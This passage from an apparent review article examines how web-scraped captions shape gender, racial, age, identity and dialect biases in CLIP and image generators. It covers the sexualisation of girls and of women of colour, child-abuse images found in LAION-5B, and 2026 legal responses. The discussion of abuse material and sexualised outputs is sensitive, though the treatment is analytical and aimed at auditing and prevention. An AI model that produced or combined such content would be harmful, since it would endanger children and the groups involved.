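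The remaining 4.35 points may have several causes. With both restrictions in place, the average for the "face" and "smiling" prompts was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the averages for "portrait" and "at work" were. Captions can hint at gender through clothes or activities without naming it. CLIP's text network could also contribute, but Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate its effect because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data.

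More fundamentally, the researchers changed the comparison without changing how the model was trained. Their results show that much of the apparent amplification came from comparing prompts with the wrong captions. The results are consistent with marking having caused the model's default, but a model that learned its default another way could produce the same numbers.

### When the model really does amplify a bias

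Some models exaggerate an imbalance in their training data even when the prompts match the training labels exactly. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained diffusion models on small datasets with a known bias. In one, each handwritten digit usually appeared on a background of a particular colour. In another, nearly all the young faces were women's and nearly all the old faces were men's. The models received only a label, such as a digit or "young", in training and in generation, so a difference in wording between captions and prompts can't explain the exaggeration.

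The researchers then varied the guidance strength and the number of denoising steps used to generate images from the same trained models. The digits appeared on their usual background less often than in the training data when guidance was weak, and more often when it was strong. Similarly, using few denoising steps reduced the bias and using many amplified it.

Roos and colleagues suggest that strong guidance pulls each picture toward the average example of its class, which is usually stereotypical. They also suggest that taking only a few steps introduces numerical errors that sometimes lead to a rarer result. These explanations fit the experiments, but they remain hypotheses.

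The number of steps also mattered in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose with the number of steps from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, which cut women's share by about three quarters, from 5.1 to 1.3 percent. Roos and colleagues didn't calculate a LAION baseline for lawyers, so this result shows that the model's bias depends on the settings, but it doesn't show that the bias exceeds the bias in the data.

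An auditor who compares a model with its training data should report the guidance strength, the sampling method and the number of steps, and repeat the test with other settings. If the gap between the model's output and the data closes at weaker guidance, changing the captions may be the wrong fix. Roos and colleagues argue that sampling with a very large number of steps produces output closest to what the model learned.

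Researchers also use "amplification" when comparing a model's output with real life, such as the share of women among working lawyers. A model can be more skewed than the labour market and still match the proportions in its training data exactly, so this comparison can't show whether the data or the model is responsible.

### Predicting bias across thousands of words

If captions and their pictures cause a model's associations, words with a strong bias in the dataset should also have a strong bias in the model. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender, using the labels from their audit of LAION-400M. They took words from two lists of social categories, including occupations, roles and traits, and removed any that appeared fewer than 100 times in the captions. This left 2,261 words in one list and 356 in the other.

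For each word, they found every caption that contained it and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. They used the share of women in these pictures as the dataset's bias for that word. They measured CLIP's bias with an embedding association score that compared pictures of women and men. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they used the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the category, aimed for 100 usable images, and calculated the share that showed women.

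They then fitted a straight line that predicted the model's bias from the dataset's bias. The measure of fit is R squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 0 means the line predicts no better than giving every word the average bias, and 1 means it predicts every word exactly. On the longer word list, R² for one CLIP model was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used, and was highest with pictures from LAION. It was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Other CLIP models followed the same pattern, though the fit was weaker with the shorter list, probably because that list contains more adjectives and other words that often appear in captions without people.

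#### What R squared measures

R² measures how well the counts predict differences in bias between words. These results therefore don't show that the data causes 60 to 70 percent of a model's gender bias, or what share of the bias for "mechanic" comes from the captions.

A model can strongly amplify an imbalance even when R² is perfect. Suppose four occupations have 30, 40, 60 and 70 percent women in the training pictures, and the model's pictures have 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent. A straight line fits these four points exactly, so R² is 1. But by the formula Seshadri and colleagues used, the model amplifies the imbalance by an average of 15 percentage points.

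R² also doesn't show what caused the pattern. The CLIP models in the test had trained on LAION-400M, while Stable Diffusion had trained on subsets of LAION-5B. Yet counts from LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as CLIP's, presumably because the datasets have similar associations. Counts from another large web scrape might predict it too, even if the model had trained on none of that scrape's pairs. And a high R² can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures.

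The result is still useful, because the counts would predict very little if the models' gender associations had formed during training independently of the data. An auditor can also start by investigating the words farthest from the line, where a model's bias differs most from what the counts predict.

#### What could explain the rest

Some associations may be indirect. If captions with "ballet" mostly accompany pictures of women, and "rehearsal" often appears in the same captions as "ballet", a model could link "rehearsal" with women more strongly than expected from how often "rehearsal" itself appears with pictures of women. Girrbach and colleagues say such indirect co-occurrence is a likely influence but leave testing it to later work.

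The relationship between differences in the data and bias in the model may also be nonlinear. When the researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line, R² rose by only one to three percentage points, so nonlinearity explains little of the gap. The training algorithm and the order of the examples could also matter, but testing them would require retraining CLIP from scratch.

Measurement error must account for some of it. If a model draws men and women equally often for some word, the share of women in a sample of 100 pictures will commonly be off by up to 10 points. The counts also include captions that state gender. Seshadri and colleagues got a closer match without those captions, so a regression that leaves them out might predict the models' bias better.

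For race and ethnicity, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The gender result therefore doesn't show that dataset counts explain a model's racial bias.

### Retraining on altered captions

In their masked-colour experiment, Park and colleagues changed only the captions. This is harder with web data, where changing the captions often also changes which pictures are chosen.

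*Parrot captions* are captions that repeat writing visible in the picture, such as the words on a poster. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) describes CLIP models trained under the same settings on different subsets of LAION-2B, chosen partly by how much of this repetition they contained. The models easily learned to match writing with captions but failed to connect the words with the rest of the picture. This is good evidence that parrot captions teach CLIP to read. However, the subsets also contained different pictures, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the captions. The same limit applies when researchers balance a dataset by changing which image-caption pairs it contains, as in *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

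Replacing the captions comes closer to testing whether they caused the association. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) compared CLIP models trained on web captions with CLIP models trained on captions written by BLIP2, a model that describes images. Changing the captions alone clearly changed what CLIP learned. On the same 128 million unfiltered pictures, the model trained on web captions classified 17.6 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 28.1 percent for the one trained on BLIP2 captions.

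The same researchers tested gender recognition after filtering each set to the 30 percent of image-caption pairs with the best CLIP scores. The model trained on web captions recognised 88.8 percent of White men as men but only 47.1 percent of White women as women. With BLIP2 captions, the figures were 73.7 and 70.8 percent, and accuracy for Black women rose from 20.3 to 36.9 percent. The web captions seem to have biased the model toward answering "male". But filtering each set separately left different pictures in the two sets, so the captions may not explain the whole difference.

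*Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) kept the pictures fixed and changed only the gender words in their captions. The researchers trained one captioning model on captions with neutral words in place of gendered ones, and compared it with an ordinary model whose output they neutralised afterwards. The two did about equally well on a standard test, but the model trained on neutral captions did better on unusual pictures, especially those of women. The ordinary model had evidently used its guess about gender to help choose other words, such as those for the activity. This is direct evidence that gender words in captions affect more than how a model describes gender, although these models write captions rather than draw pictures.

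#### The same million pictures with different captions

Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, ran the test on an image generator. They continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on 1 million LAION pictures, always in the same order and with the same settings. One model received the original alt text. Others received descriptions written by the model InternVL2, including one set of long descriptions and one of random lengths. Each model then generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations, and a classifier labelled the gender of the people shown.

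Men made up 68 percent of the people in the training pictures, averaged across occupations. The table shows how often the captions referred to men and how often the models drew men.

| Captions in the additional training | Men in the captions (%) | Men in the generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 52 |
| Original alt text | 41 | 62 |
| Long descriptions | 68 | 70 |
| Descriptions of random length | 67 | 70 |

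Since the pictures were identical, the difference between 62 and 70 percent must come from the captions or from chance variation in training. The two models trained on InternVL2's descriptions both reached 70 percent, which suggests that chance had little effect. Captions therefore affect a model's gender bias.

The captions don't determine the model's output, however. The model trained on alt text started at 52 percent men and rose to 62, closer to the share in the pictures, although its captions referred to men only 41 percent of the time. In the supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, the researchers suggest that the pictures have the most influence, but add that neither pictures nor captions predict the output reliably. For "psychologist", one gender made up less than 30 percent of the training pictures and captions but about 80 percent of the generated images. Few of the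 training pictures showed psychologists, so the model may have kept much of what it had learned before.

The result also seems to conflict with the marking explanation. If the 41 percent counts only captions that state a gender, the alt text must have stated it about three times as often for women as for men. If the rates were 30 and 10 percent, for example, men would make up 73 percent of the captions that don't state a gender, more than their 68 percent of the pictures. If marking were the main influence, the model trained on alt text should have drawn more men than the others, but it drew fewer.

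This may be because alt text is often unrelated to the picture and so changed the model less in either direction. All the models started from the same partly trained version, whose output was close to even, and the one trained on the noisiest captions stayed closest to that starting point. Brack and colleagues believe that starting from an existing model had little effect on their main findings. That is more convincing for image quality than for gender, where the result in question is so close to the starting point.

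The alt text and the written descriptions also differed in length, accuracy, vocabulary and how often they named an occupation, so the experiment shows that captions matter but not which captioning habit does. To test marking alone, an experimenter could keep the original alt text and delete gender words from randomly chosen captions of women until those captions contained gender words as often as captions of men. For the 1,000 mechanics, this would raise women's share of the bare captions from 10.3 to 20 percent. If marking caused the model's default, a model trained from scratch on the edited captions should draw about twice as many female mechanics as one trained on the originals.

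Such a test needs captions that match the pictures the model is trained on. Developers often crop pictures to a square before training, which can remove something the caption mentions. For *i1* (2026), an openly documented image generator, researchers used one model to caption the full and cropped versions of the training pictures. Training on captions of the cropped pictures gave better results. An experimenter who ignored cropping could mistake its effect for that of a captioning habit.

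Brack and colleagues have released more than 39 million captions for their million pictures. Other researchers can use these captions to repeat the gender comparison with a different starting model, or edit one kind of word in them at a time.

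## Age terms and sexual content

The words "girl" and "boy" indicate both age and gender, so a model that links women with sexual pictures can extend that link to girls through their shared gender. English speakers also call grown women "girls" more freely than they call grown men "boys", so many captions use a word for a child to describe an adult. Adult sites also label adult performers with words that suggest youth, so in pooled captions the same word appears with both school photographs and pornography.

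How much this affects a model depends on what share of a word's captions are explicit, and no published audit gives that share. The nearest measurement is the CommonPool sample in which Hong and colleagues found five explicit captions with words that suggest youth. That scales to about 160,000 captions in the whole dataset, but with only five cases the true number could be less than half or more than double that. The total number of captions with these words is also unknown. The explicit share would be one in ten if the total were 1.6 million and one in a hundred if it were 16 million.

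### Pictures of professionals

In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (2022), Wolfe, Yang and colleagues tested eight CLIP models from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M. They collected 20 photographs of women and 20 of men for each of three fields (science, medicine and business), leaving out anything suggestive. They then used an embedding association test to compare the photographs with two sets of texts, one naming the profession and the other describing the person as a sexual partner.

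Women's pictures were significantly more associated with the sexual texts than men's pictures were in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The largest effect size was 1.20. The LAION-400M model had a significant effect in all three fields, so the pattern isn't limited to OpenAI's private data.

However, the scores are relative, so a model that failed to recognise women as executives would also get a positive score, even if it did not especially associate women with sex. The effect sizes alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

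Another experiment used photographs of ten women who posed with the same expressions both fully and partly clothed. Seven of the nine models associated text naming strong anger more closely with the fully clothed pictures. A captioning program built on CLIP also mentioned emotions less than half as often when the women were partly clothed. This could be because captions on adult sites rarely mention how a performer feels, but Wolfe and colleagues did not examine the training captions.

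### Generated pictures of girls and boys

The same researchers tested two early image generators, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with non-sexual prompts for pictures of people aged 12 to 18. They used an NSFW classifier to assess the results and did not look at any pictures of under-18s. Depending on the age requested, the classifier flagged up to 73 percent of the pictures of girls from VQGAN-CLIP and up to 42 percent of those from Stable Diffusion. It flagged no more than 9 percent of the pictures of boys from either system.

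A classifier biased toward flagging women could have produced this gap. To check, two of the researchers labelled 200 VQGAN-CLIP pictures of 18-year-olds by hand.

| Judge | Women's pictures sexualised (%) | Men's pictures sexualised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 75 | 9 |
| Second researcher | 88 | 12 |
| NSFW classifier | 47 | 3 |

The classifier undercounted sexualised pictures of both genders, so the real rates were probably higher than the published ones. It missed a larger share of the men's pictures, which exaggerated the ratio between women and men. By its count, the system sexualised women about 16 times as often as men, compared with seven or eight times by the researchers' counts.

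### Which links are measured and which are inferred

| Link in the chain | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit captions contain words that suggest youth | Measured in a very small sample | Five of 211 explicit captions from CommonPool |
| Explicit uses are common enough to change what a model learns from the word | Inferred | No published count of each word's uses by type of site |
| CLIP associates women with sexual descriptions more than men | Measured, but only relative to professions | 18 of 27 tests statistically significant |
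| Image generators sexualise girls more than boys | Measured in two early systems | Rates of up to 73 and 42 percent for girls, and at most 9 percent for boys |
| Captions caused this difference | Inferred | No retraining on altered captions |

The last step in the argument is the weakest. Web pictures of women may be more sexualised than those of men whatever the captions say, so a model could sexualise girls because of their gender alone. The study didn't include a comparison with words for adult women, which it needed to show that age words have an additional effect. VQGAN-CLIP's results hint at such an effect, because its rate for girls rose during the teenage years. Stable Diffusion showed no such trend.

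The results also can't show which dataset was responsible, since both generators relied on CLIP models from OpenAI. LAION's captions may have contributed little.

A tester can investigate the association without generating pictures by running an embedding association test on text alone. The test would measure whether a CLIP model places age words closer to sexual vocabulary than it places words for adults of the same gender. Running it on models trained on different datasets would help show where the link came from. Finding no link would not rule one out, because the inversion experiments by Kazemi and colleagues exposed sexual associations that CLIP's text embeddings did not reveal.

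### Young people without a suitable label

CLIP can also misclassify young people because the tester has not given it a suitable label for them. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP sort 10,000 photographs from FairFace using labels for race and gender, plus three terms for criminals or suspicious people and four for animals. CLIP gave one of those seven degrading labels to 29.5 percent of people aged 10 to 19.

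Adding a single label, "child", cut that figure to 14.7 percent. The rate for people in their thirties barely changed, from 13.9 to 13.4 percent. Both runs used the same model and photographs. The race and gender labels presumably suited adults best, so a young face matched none of them well and an unrelated label could score highest. "Child" may in turn be a poor fit for a 17-year-old, which could explain why about one in seven people aged 10 to 19 still received a degrading label.

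Agarwal and colleagues included no sexual labels, so their experiment isn't evidence of a link between age words and sexual content. It is relevant because dataset builders use CLIP to sort and filter pictures. If a filter has a category for explicit pictures but none for minors, it can't distinguish explicit pictures of children from those of adults.

### Race and apparent age

Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older and more sexually mature than White girls of the same age. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested four image generators for this bias. Each generated 360 pictures, half of Black girls and half of White girls, with requested ages of 10, 14 and 18. The researchers recruited 192 people in the United States to estimate the age of the person shown and rate from 1 to 5 how revealing her clothes were. Six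 people judged each picture.

The largest gaps in apparent age were at a requested age of 18, so they describe young adults. At that age, Black girls looked 2.2 years older than White girls in pictures from Meta's generator and 3.5 years older in those from Playground v2.5. At 10 and 14, the gap was at most 1.2 years, and only one of the four differences was significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence on clothing is stronger for Playground, which drew Black girls in more revealing clothes at all three ages, by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

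The other two generators showed no significant racial gap in clothing and no consistent gap in age. But at ages 14 and 18, their pictures of both groups scored as more revealing than those from Meta and Playground. An audit that reported only the difference between groups would have made these two look better than they were.

The raters may have contributed to the age gap. Castleman and Korolova cite research in which people overestimated the ages of real Black children, and raters could do the same with generated images. This can't fully explain the gap, because for one generator the raters judged Black 10-year-olds to be 1.2 years younger than White ones. The requests also mentioned the girls' looks, so the scores don't show how the generators would respond to requests that didn't.

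The study did not trace the gap to training data. Pooling is one possible cause, since adding a word for an ethnic group to an age word could give more weight to captions from adult sites. The 2021 audit of LAION-400M found pornographic terms in many captions that contained words for South Asian and Latina women, but it reported no comparable count for Black women or girls. The generators could also have learned the bias from the pictures.

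### Abuse material in LAION-5B

LAION-5B also contained links to images of actual child sexual abuse. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked the dataset for the Stanford Internet Observatory. He mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, so the researchers did not have to view any of it. He found many hundreds of known images, along with others that outside organisations later confirmed. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* lists mainstream social media and popular adult video sites among the sources.

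LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. According to LAION (2024), it checked the dataset against about 16 million fingerprints supplied by two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It also used a list from Thiel. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. The safer of the new dataset's two versions also leaves out most adult sexual content. That version omits about 176 million of the original pairs, or 3 percent.

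LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead. But the limit applies only to material that the organisations knew about by July 2024, because fingerprint matching can't find a picture that nobody has reported. LAION also concluded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough, and it advises anyone building a dataset from the web to obtain fingerprint lists from expert organisations.

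Cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group wanted people with training sets built from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned, and wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. By September 2024, Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

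The abuse images in LAION-5B are unlikely to explain why early generators sexualised girls so often. These images made up a tiny fraction of the dataset's 5.85 billion pairs, and the CLIP model behind VQGAN-CLIP was not trained on LAION-5B. Ordinary adult content is far more plentiful and a more likely source of the link between age words and sexual content. Dataset builders must remove abuse images because each one records a crime against a child, and its circulation causes further harm. But removing them would probably leave the link almost unchanged.

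### Keeping children and adult sexual content apart

Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology to protect children from sexual abuse, recommends a broader change to training data. Its *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) asks developers of openly released models to do their best to keep depictions of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. The recommendation covers images, video and audio.

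The reason is compositional generalisation, the ability to combine concepts that appeared only separately in a model's training data. In the masked-colour experiment, the models trained on complete captions did this when they drew a blue triangle. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse material.

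This is a different problem from entanglement, in which a model adds sexual content that nobody requested. Better captions should make entanglement less likely, but they may also make a model better at combining concepts on request, as complete captions did for colours and shapes. Recaptioning therefore can't replace separation.

The evidence for compositional generalisation comes largely from simple artificial pictures, and Thorn acknowledges that researchers don't yet know when and how models do it. The case for separation rests more on how serious the harm would be than on any measurement of how likely it is. Thorn expects separation to make deliberate misuse harder but not impossible, and warns that removing too much data could weaken a model's other abilities.

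A developer can keep adult sexual content and images of children apart in a training set by removing either one. Removing the sexual content, as the safer version of Re-LAION-5B does, seems to limit a general-purpose generator less, because such a generator may well need to depict children in scenes of a school or a family. Removing images of children instead requires a filter that can recognise children reliably.

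Separating the images may still leave a link in the text, so both the captions and the text encoder need checking. Birhane and colleagues found captions describing sexual violence attached to inoffensive pictures, which an image filter would keep. A developer who uses a ready-made CLIP text encoder also inherits whatever it learned from its own training data.

### Commitments and law in 2026

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which the IWF recorded age and gender. That figure largely reflects what offenders chose to make, so it doesn't measure how models respond to innocent requests.

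In April 2024, ten companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to Thorn's child-safety principles (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). They agreed to address the risk of training on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content, but the shared principles don't prescribe a method. Stability AI went further in its own version, *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, and explicitly pledged to separate the two in its training data.

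Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that leading companies had filtered several training datasets for abuse material, but that more companies needed measures to stop models from combining concepts. It also warns that general filters for adult content can miss signs specific to child abuse. Its progress figures rely partly on the companies' own reports, which Thorn did not verify.

A working group at IEEE, an engineering association, has also drafted a technical standard on child safety in generative AI. The group voted in September 2025 to put the draft to a ballot, and IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed the standard as a project in July 2026.

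Some of these obligations are now law in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, explains that the ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider whose model sexualised children in response to innocent requests could therefore break the law without intending to. Published tests may matter because a provider would find it hard to call a documented result unforeseeable. A separate update to EU criminal law has provisional political agreement but still needs formal adoption.

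The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The official text marks that section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. Testing whether a model can produce abuse images may itself be a crime. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, describes powers for ministers to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. Testers without authorisation can follow Thorn's suggestion to assess a model's ability to depict children separately from its ability to produce adult sexual content, without ever combining the two.

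Another part of the Act may affect what adult sites publish. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it has been an offence in England and Wales since 6 November 2026 to possess or publish realistic pornography in which a participant appears to be under 16 or pretending to be. The offence depends on what the picture shows, so it may not cover a youthful label on a picture of someone who is plainly an adult. Even if sites drop such labels, the old captions will remain in datasets that already copied them.

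## Identity terms, slang and dialect words

Adult sites use words for ethnicity, nationality and sexual orientation as genre labels, much as they use words for age. "Latina" and "lesbian" are ordinary descriptions on most pages but search categories on those sites. Other words also change meaning depending on the source. "Nude" means beige on a shoe shop's page, and some writers use "queer" as an insult while others use it as a neutral or proud description.

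### Queer identity terms in LAION-400M

In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) set out a plan for auditing how a dataset represents people. The auditor measures who is in the data, what else is in it, and which groups appear with which content. As a trial, they applied the plan to queer identity terms in LAION-400M. They found the terms with software that recognises concepts in text, then used a topic classifier to see which subjects went with each one. They used a second classifier to check the paired pictures for sexual content.

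The words that appeared most often with each term were mainly other queer identity terms, but the topics included many sexual subjects and activities. "Transsexual", which the researchers describe as generally derogatory, had strong links to sexual topics. So did "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". Marking could explain this odd result. Few people would caption a holiday photograph "heterosexual couple", so the captions that use the word may come largely from sites where orientation is a search category. The published results aren't split by site, so this can't be checked from them.

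Díaz and colleagues call the audit a toy example and don't report error rates for their classifiers. A topic classifier that had learned to treat queer terms as sexual would produce similar results from non-sexual captions, so an auditor should read a sample of captions for each term before relying on the topics. Díaz and colleagues also warn that filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms. A model would then have far fewer examples from which to learn their ordinary meanings.

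#### Gender identity in generated pictures

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) tested gender-identity terms in the image generators DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They put the terms into ten templates, such as a person "at a corporate event", and six people labelled 984 of the resulting images. Actual or implied nudity appeared in 12 percent of images for trans terms and 14 percent for "two-spirit", a term for some Indigenous North American gender identities. Both rates were significantly higher than for prompts that said only "man", "woman" or "person".

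The rate was also 8 percent for prompts with "cisgender", which describes people whose gender matches the one recorded at birth. Like "heterosexuality", the word describes a majority that people rarely need to name. Ungless and colleagues suggest that the "gender" in the word may have triggered the nudity. The images were divided among seven groups of terms, leaving too few in each to establish small differences between groups.

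The safety systems also caused problems. DALL·E 2 refused some prompts for a smiling person stroking a dog when they described the person as "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender", but accepted the same prompts with only "man" or "woman". The researchers suspect that the filter reacted to "stroking" next to a gender-identity term. Stable Diffusion blacked out some pictures of a "transgender man at a corporate event", yet produced pornographic pictures for other prompts. A sexual association can therefore lead a system to block images of a group as well as sexualise the group.

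### Nationality and sexualised pictures of women

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photographs of people from 27 countries, generating 50 images per prompt. The model's own filter replaced 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru with black squares, so the researchers ran a separate NSFW detector on all the results. That detector scores each image in five categories, including "sexy", meaning sexually explicit but not pornographic, and "neutral".

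| Country in the prompt "woman from ..." | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Ghosh and Caliskan describe the scores as probabilities, but the two averages for Colombia add up to 1.24, which is impossible for mutually exclusive categories, so the scores are safer to read as a ranking. They count an image as NSFW if its "sexy" score is higher than its "neutral" score. On average, pictures of women from the four Latin American countries meet that criterion, but pictures of Indian women don't. Egyptian women, whom they also describe as highly sexualised, scored lower than American women. The evidence is strong for Latin America and weaker for India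 and Egypt.

Captions are a plausible source of the Latin American result. In the 2021 audit of LAION-400M, 28 percent of captions with "Latina" also had a term from a list of mostly sexual words. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) repeats a press report that 20 percent of the "Latina" captions used to train Stable Diffusion had explicit terms. But the prompts used "woman from Venezuela", not "Latina". Either the model extended the association from the ethnic label to the country, or adult sites also use country names as labels. An auditor could check by counting the captions that name each country on each type of site.

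Framing also matters. Pictures of British and American women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American women showed more of the body. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses a more controlled design. Its prompts all specify a full-body photo and combine six racial or ethnic labels with everyday actions such as riding a bike.

### "American" and White

A nationality word can also exclude people. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures and was trained mostly on image-caption pairs from LAION-400M. They used 597 portraits of volunteers recruited in the United States, who had stated their own race or ethnicity. When asked "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 97 percent of White people, 68 percent of Black people, 61 percent of Latino people and 3 percent of Asian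 people. When asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53 percent of the portraits of Asian people.

The evidence for CLIP is less direct, because CLIP can't answer questions. In an embedding association test, it placed White faces closer than Asian or Latino faces to words such as "we" and "our", with effect sizes of about 0.45, but showed no difference between White and Black faces. It also placed White faces closer than Asian, Latino or Black faces to "a photo of someone who is patriotic". These texts stand in for American identity, but none of them contains the word "American".

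In another experiment, the researchers gave a CLIP-guided image generator each portrait as a starting point, with the prompt "an American person". In the portraits of Black volunteers, the skin on the forehead became 35 percent brighter. Some of that change could come from the word "person", since CLIP also matches that neutral label most closely to White faces.

Wolfe and Caliskan ranked the portraits by how well CLIP matched them to "someone who lives in" each state. The results followed the census fairly closely (R² of 0.74) but included more Black faces than the census would predict, so CLIP hadn't simply learned that the United States has a White majority. Caption conventions could explain why the country's name gives different results from the names of its states. American writers have little reason to call a White neighbour American, but they may well call an Asian neighbour "Asian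 American" or "Chinese". Nobody has tested this explanation by retraining a model on edited captions.

### What later models do with nationality words

In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had four models match faces to countries. BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, matched 67 percent of White faces to the United States and 80 percent of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo. The United States was an option for both groups, but each racial group seems to have had its own list of eight to ten countries, so the results can't show how often a model would choose the United States over every other country.

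Recent image generators still add national stereotypes. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday things, including cooking, jogging and working on a laptop. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4 percent of the 2,060 images, including 70.4 percent of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0 percent of those for South Asia. In the jogging and football images, clothes unsuitable for sport appeared in 13.6 percent of DALL-E 3's images and 18.2 percent of those from the newer Gemini model.

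Some of this came from prompt rewriting. OpenAI's system expanded a request for a Saudi couple cooking at home into one that specified traditional Saudi dress. The word "traditional" appeared in the rewritten prompts for 50.3 percent of the DALL-E 3 images that showed such clothing and 16.6 percent of those that didn't. Alsudais couldn't check this for Gemini because its rewritten prompts weren't available.

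CLIP also gave images with traditional clothing higher scores when the text named the country. This preference weakened or reversed when the text left the country out. If CLIP behaves the same way with real photographs, filtering a dataset by CLIP score will favour pictures of a country's people in traditional clothing over those in jeans.

There is less evidence about whether newer generators still sexualise women of particular nationalities. In *Imagining the Far East* (2025), participants described sexualised or overly feminine pictures of East Asian women from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, including low-cut tops and miniskirts. This contrasts with the low score for "woman from Japan" in Stable Diffusion 2.1. But the participants were recalling pictures that had bothered them, so their reports don't show how often such pictures appear. Balestri's 2026 tests also don't show whether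 "American" still means White, because his prompts used "a person" and similar neutral terms.

### How a rare local sense loses to a common one

Image models can also miss a word's dialect meaning. In African American English, "whip" can mean a car, but DALL-E Mini didn't draw one for "a man driving his whip". If 3 of every 100 captions with "whip" are about cars, and "driving" is ten times as common in those captions as in the rest, then by the pooling formula the car sense accounts for 30 of every 127 captions with both words, or 24 percent. "Driving" would have to be more than 32 times as common in the car captions for the car sense to be more likely.

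The figure of 3 in 100 is realistic. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *DialectGen*, searched LAION-2B for words from five dialects of English. For dialect words that also have a standard meaning, they read sample captions and calculated

dialect sense rate = dialect uses / (dialect uses + standard uses)

For words with no other meaning, such as "brinjal", Indian English for aubergine, they compared frequencies instead:

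dialect share = uses of the dialect word / (uses of the dialect word + uses of its standard equivalent)

They also tested 17 image and video generators on 2,100 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one used a dialect word in place of a standard one. Two speakers of the dialect had to confirm that both prompts meant the same thing and that the dialect version wasn't ambiguous. An automatic score measured how well each picture matched the standard prompt. The drop is the percentage by which this score fell when the dialect word was used. The table shows the drop for short prompts in Stable Diffusion XL, which uses a text encoder trained on LAION.

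| Dialect | Dialect share in LAION-2B | Dialect sense rate in LAION-2B | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 0.37 | 0.26 | 8% |
| African American | 0.09 | 0.03 | 23% |
| Singaporean | 0.07 | 0.00 | 22% |
| Indian | 0.03 | 0.00 | 39% |
| Chicano | 0.01 | 0.00 | 41% |

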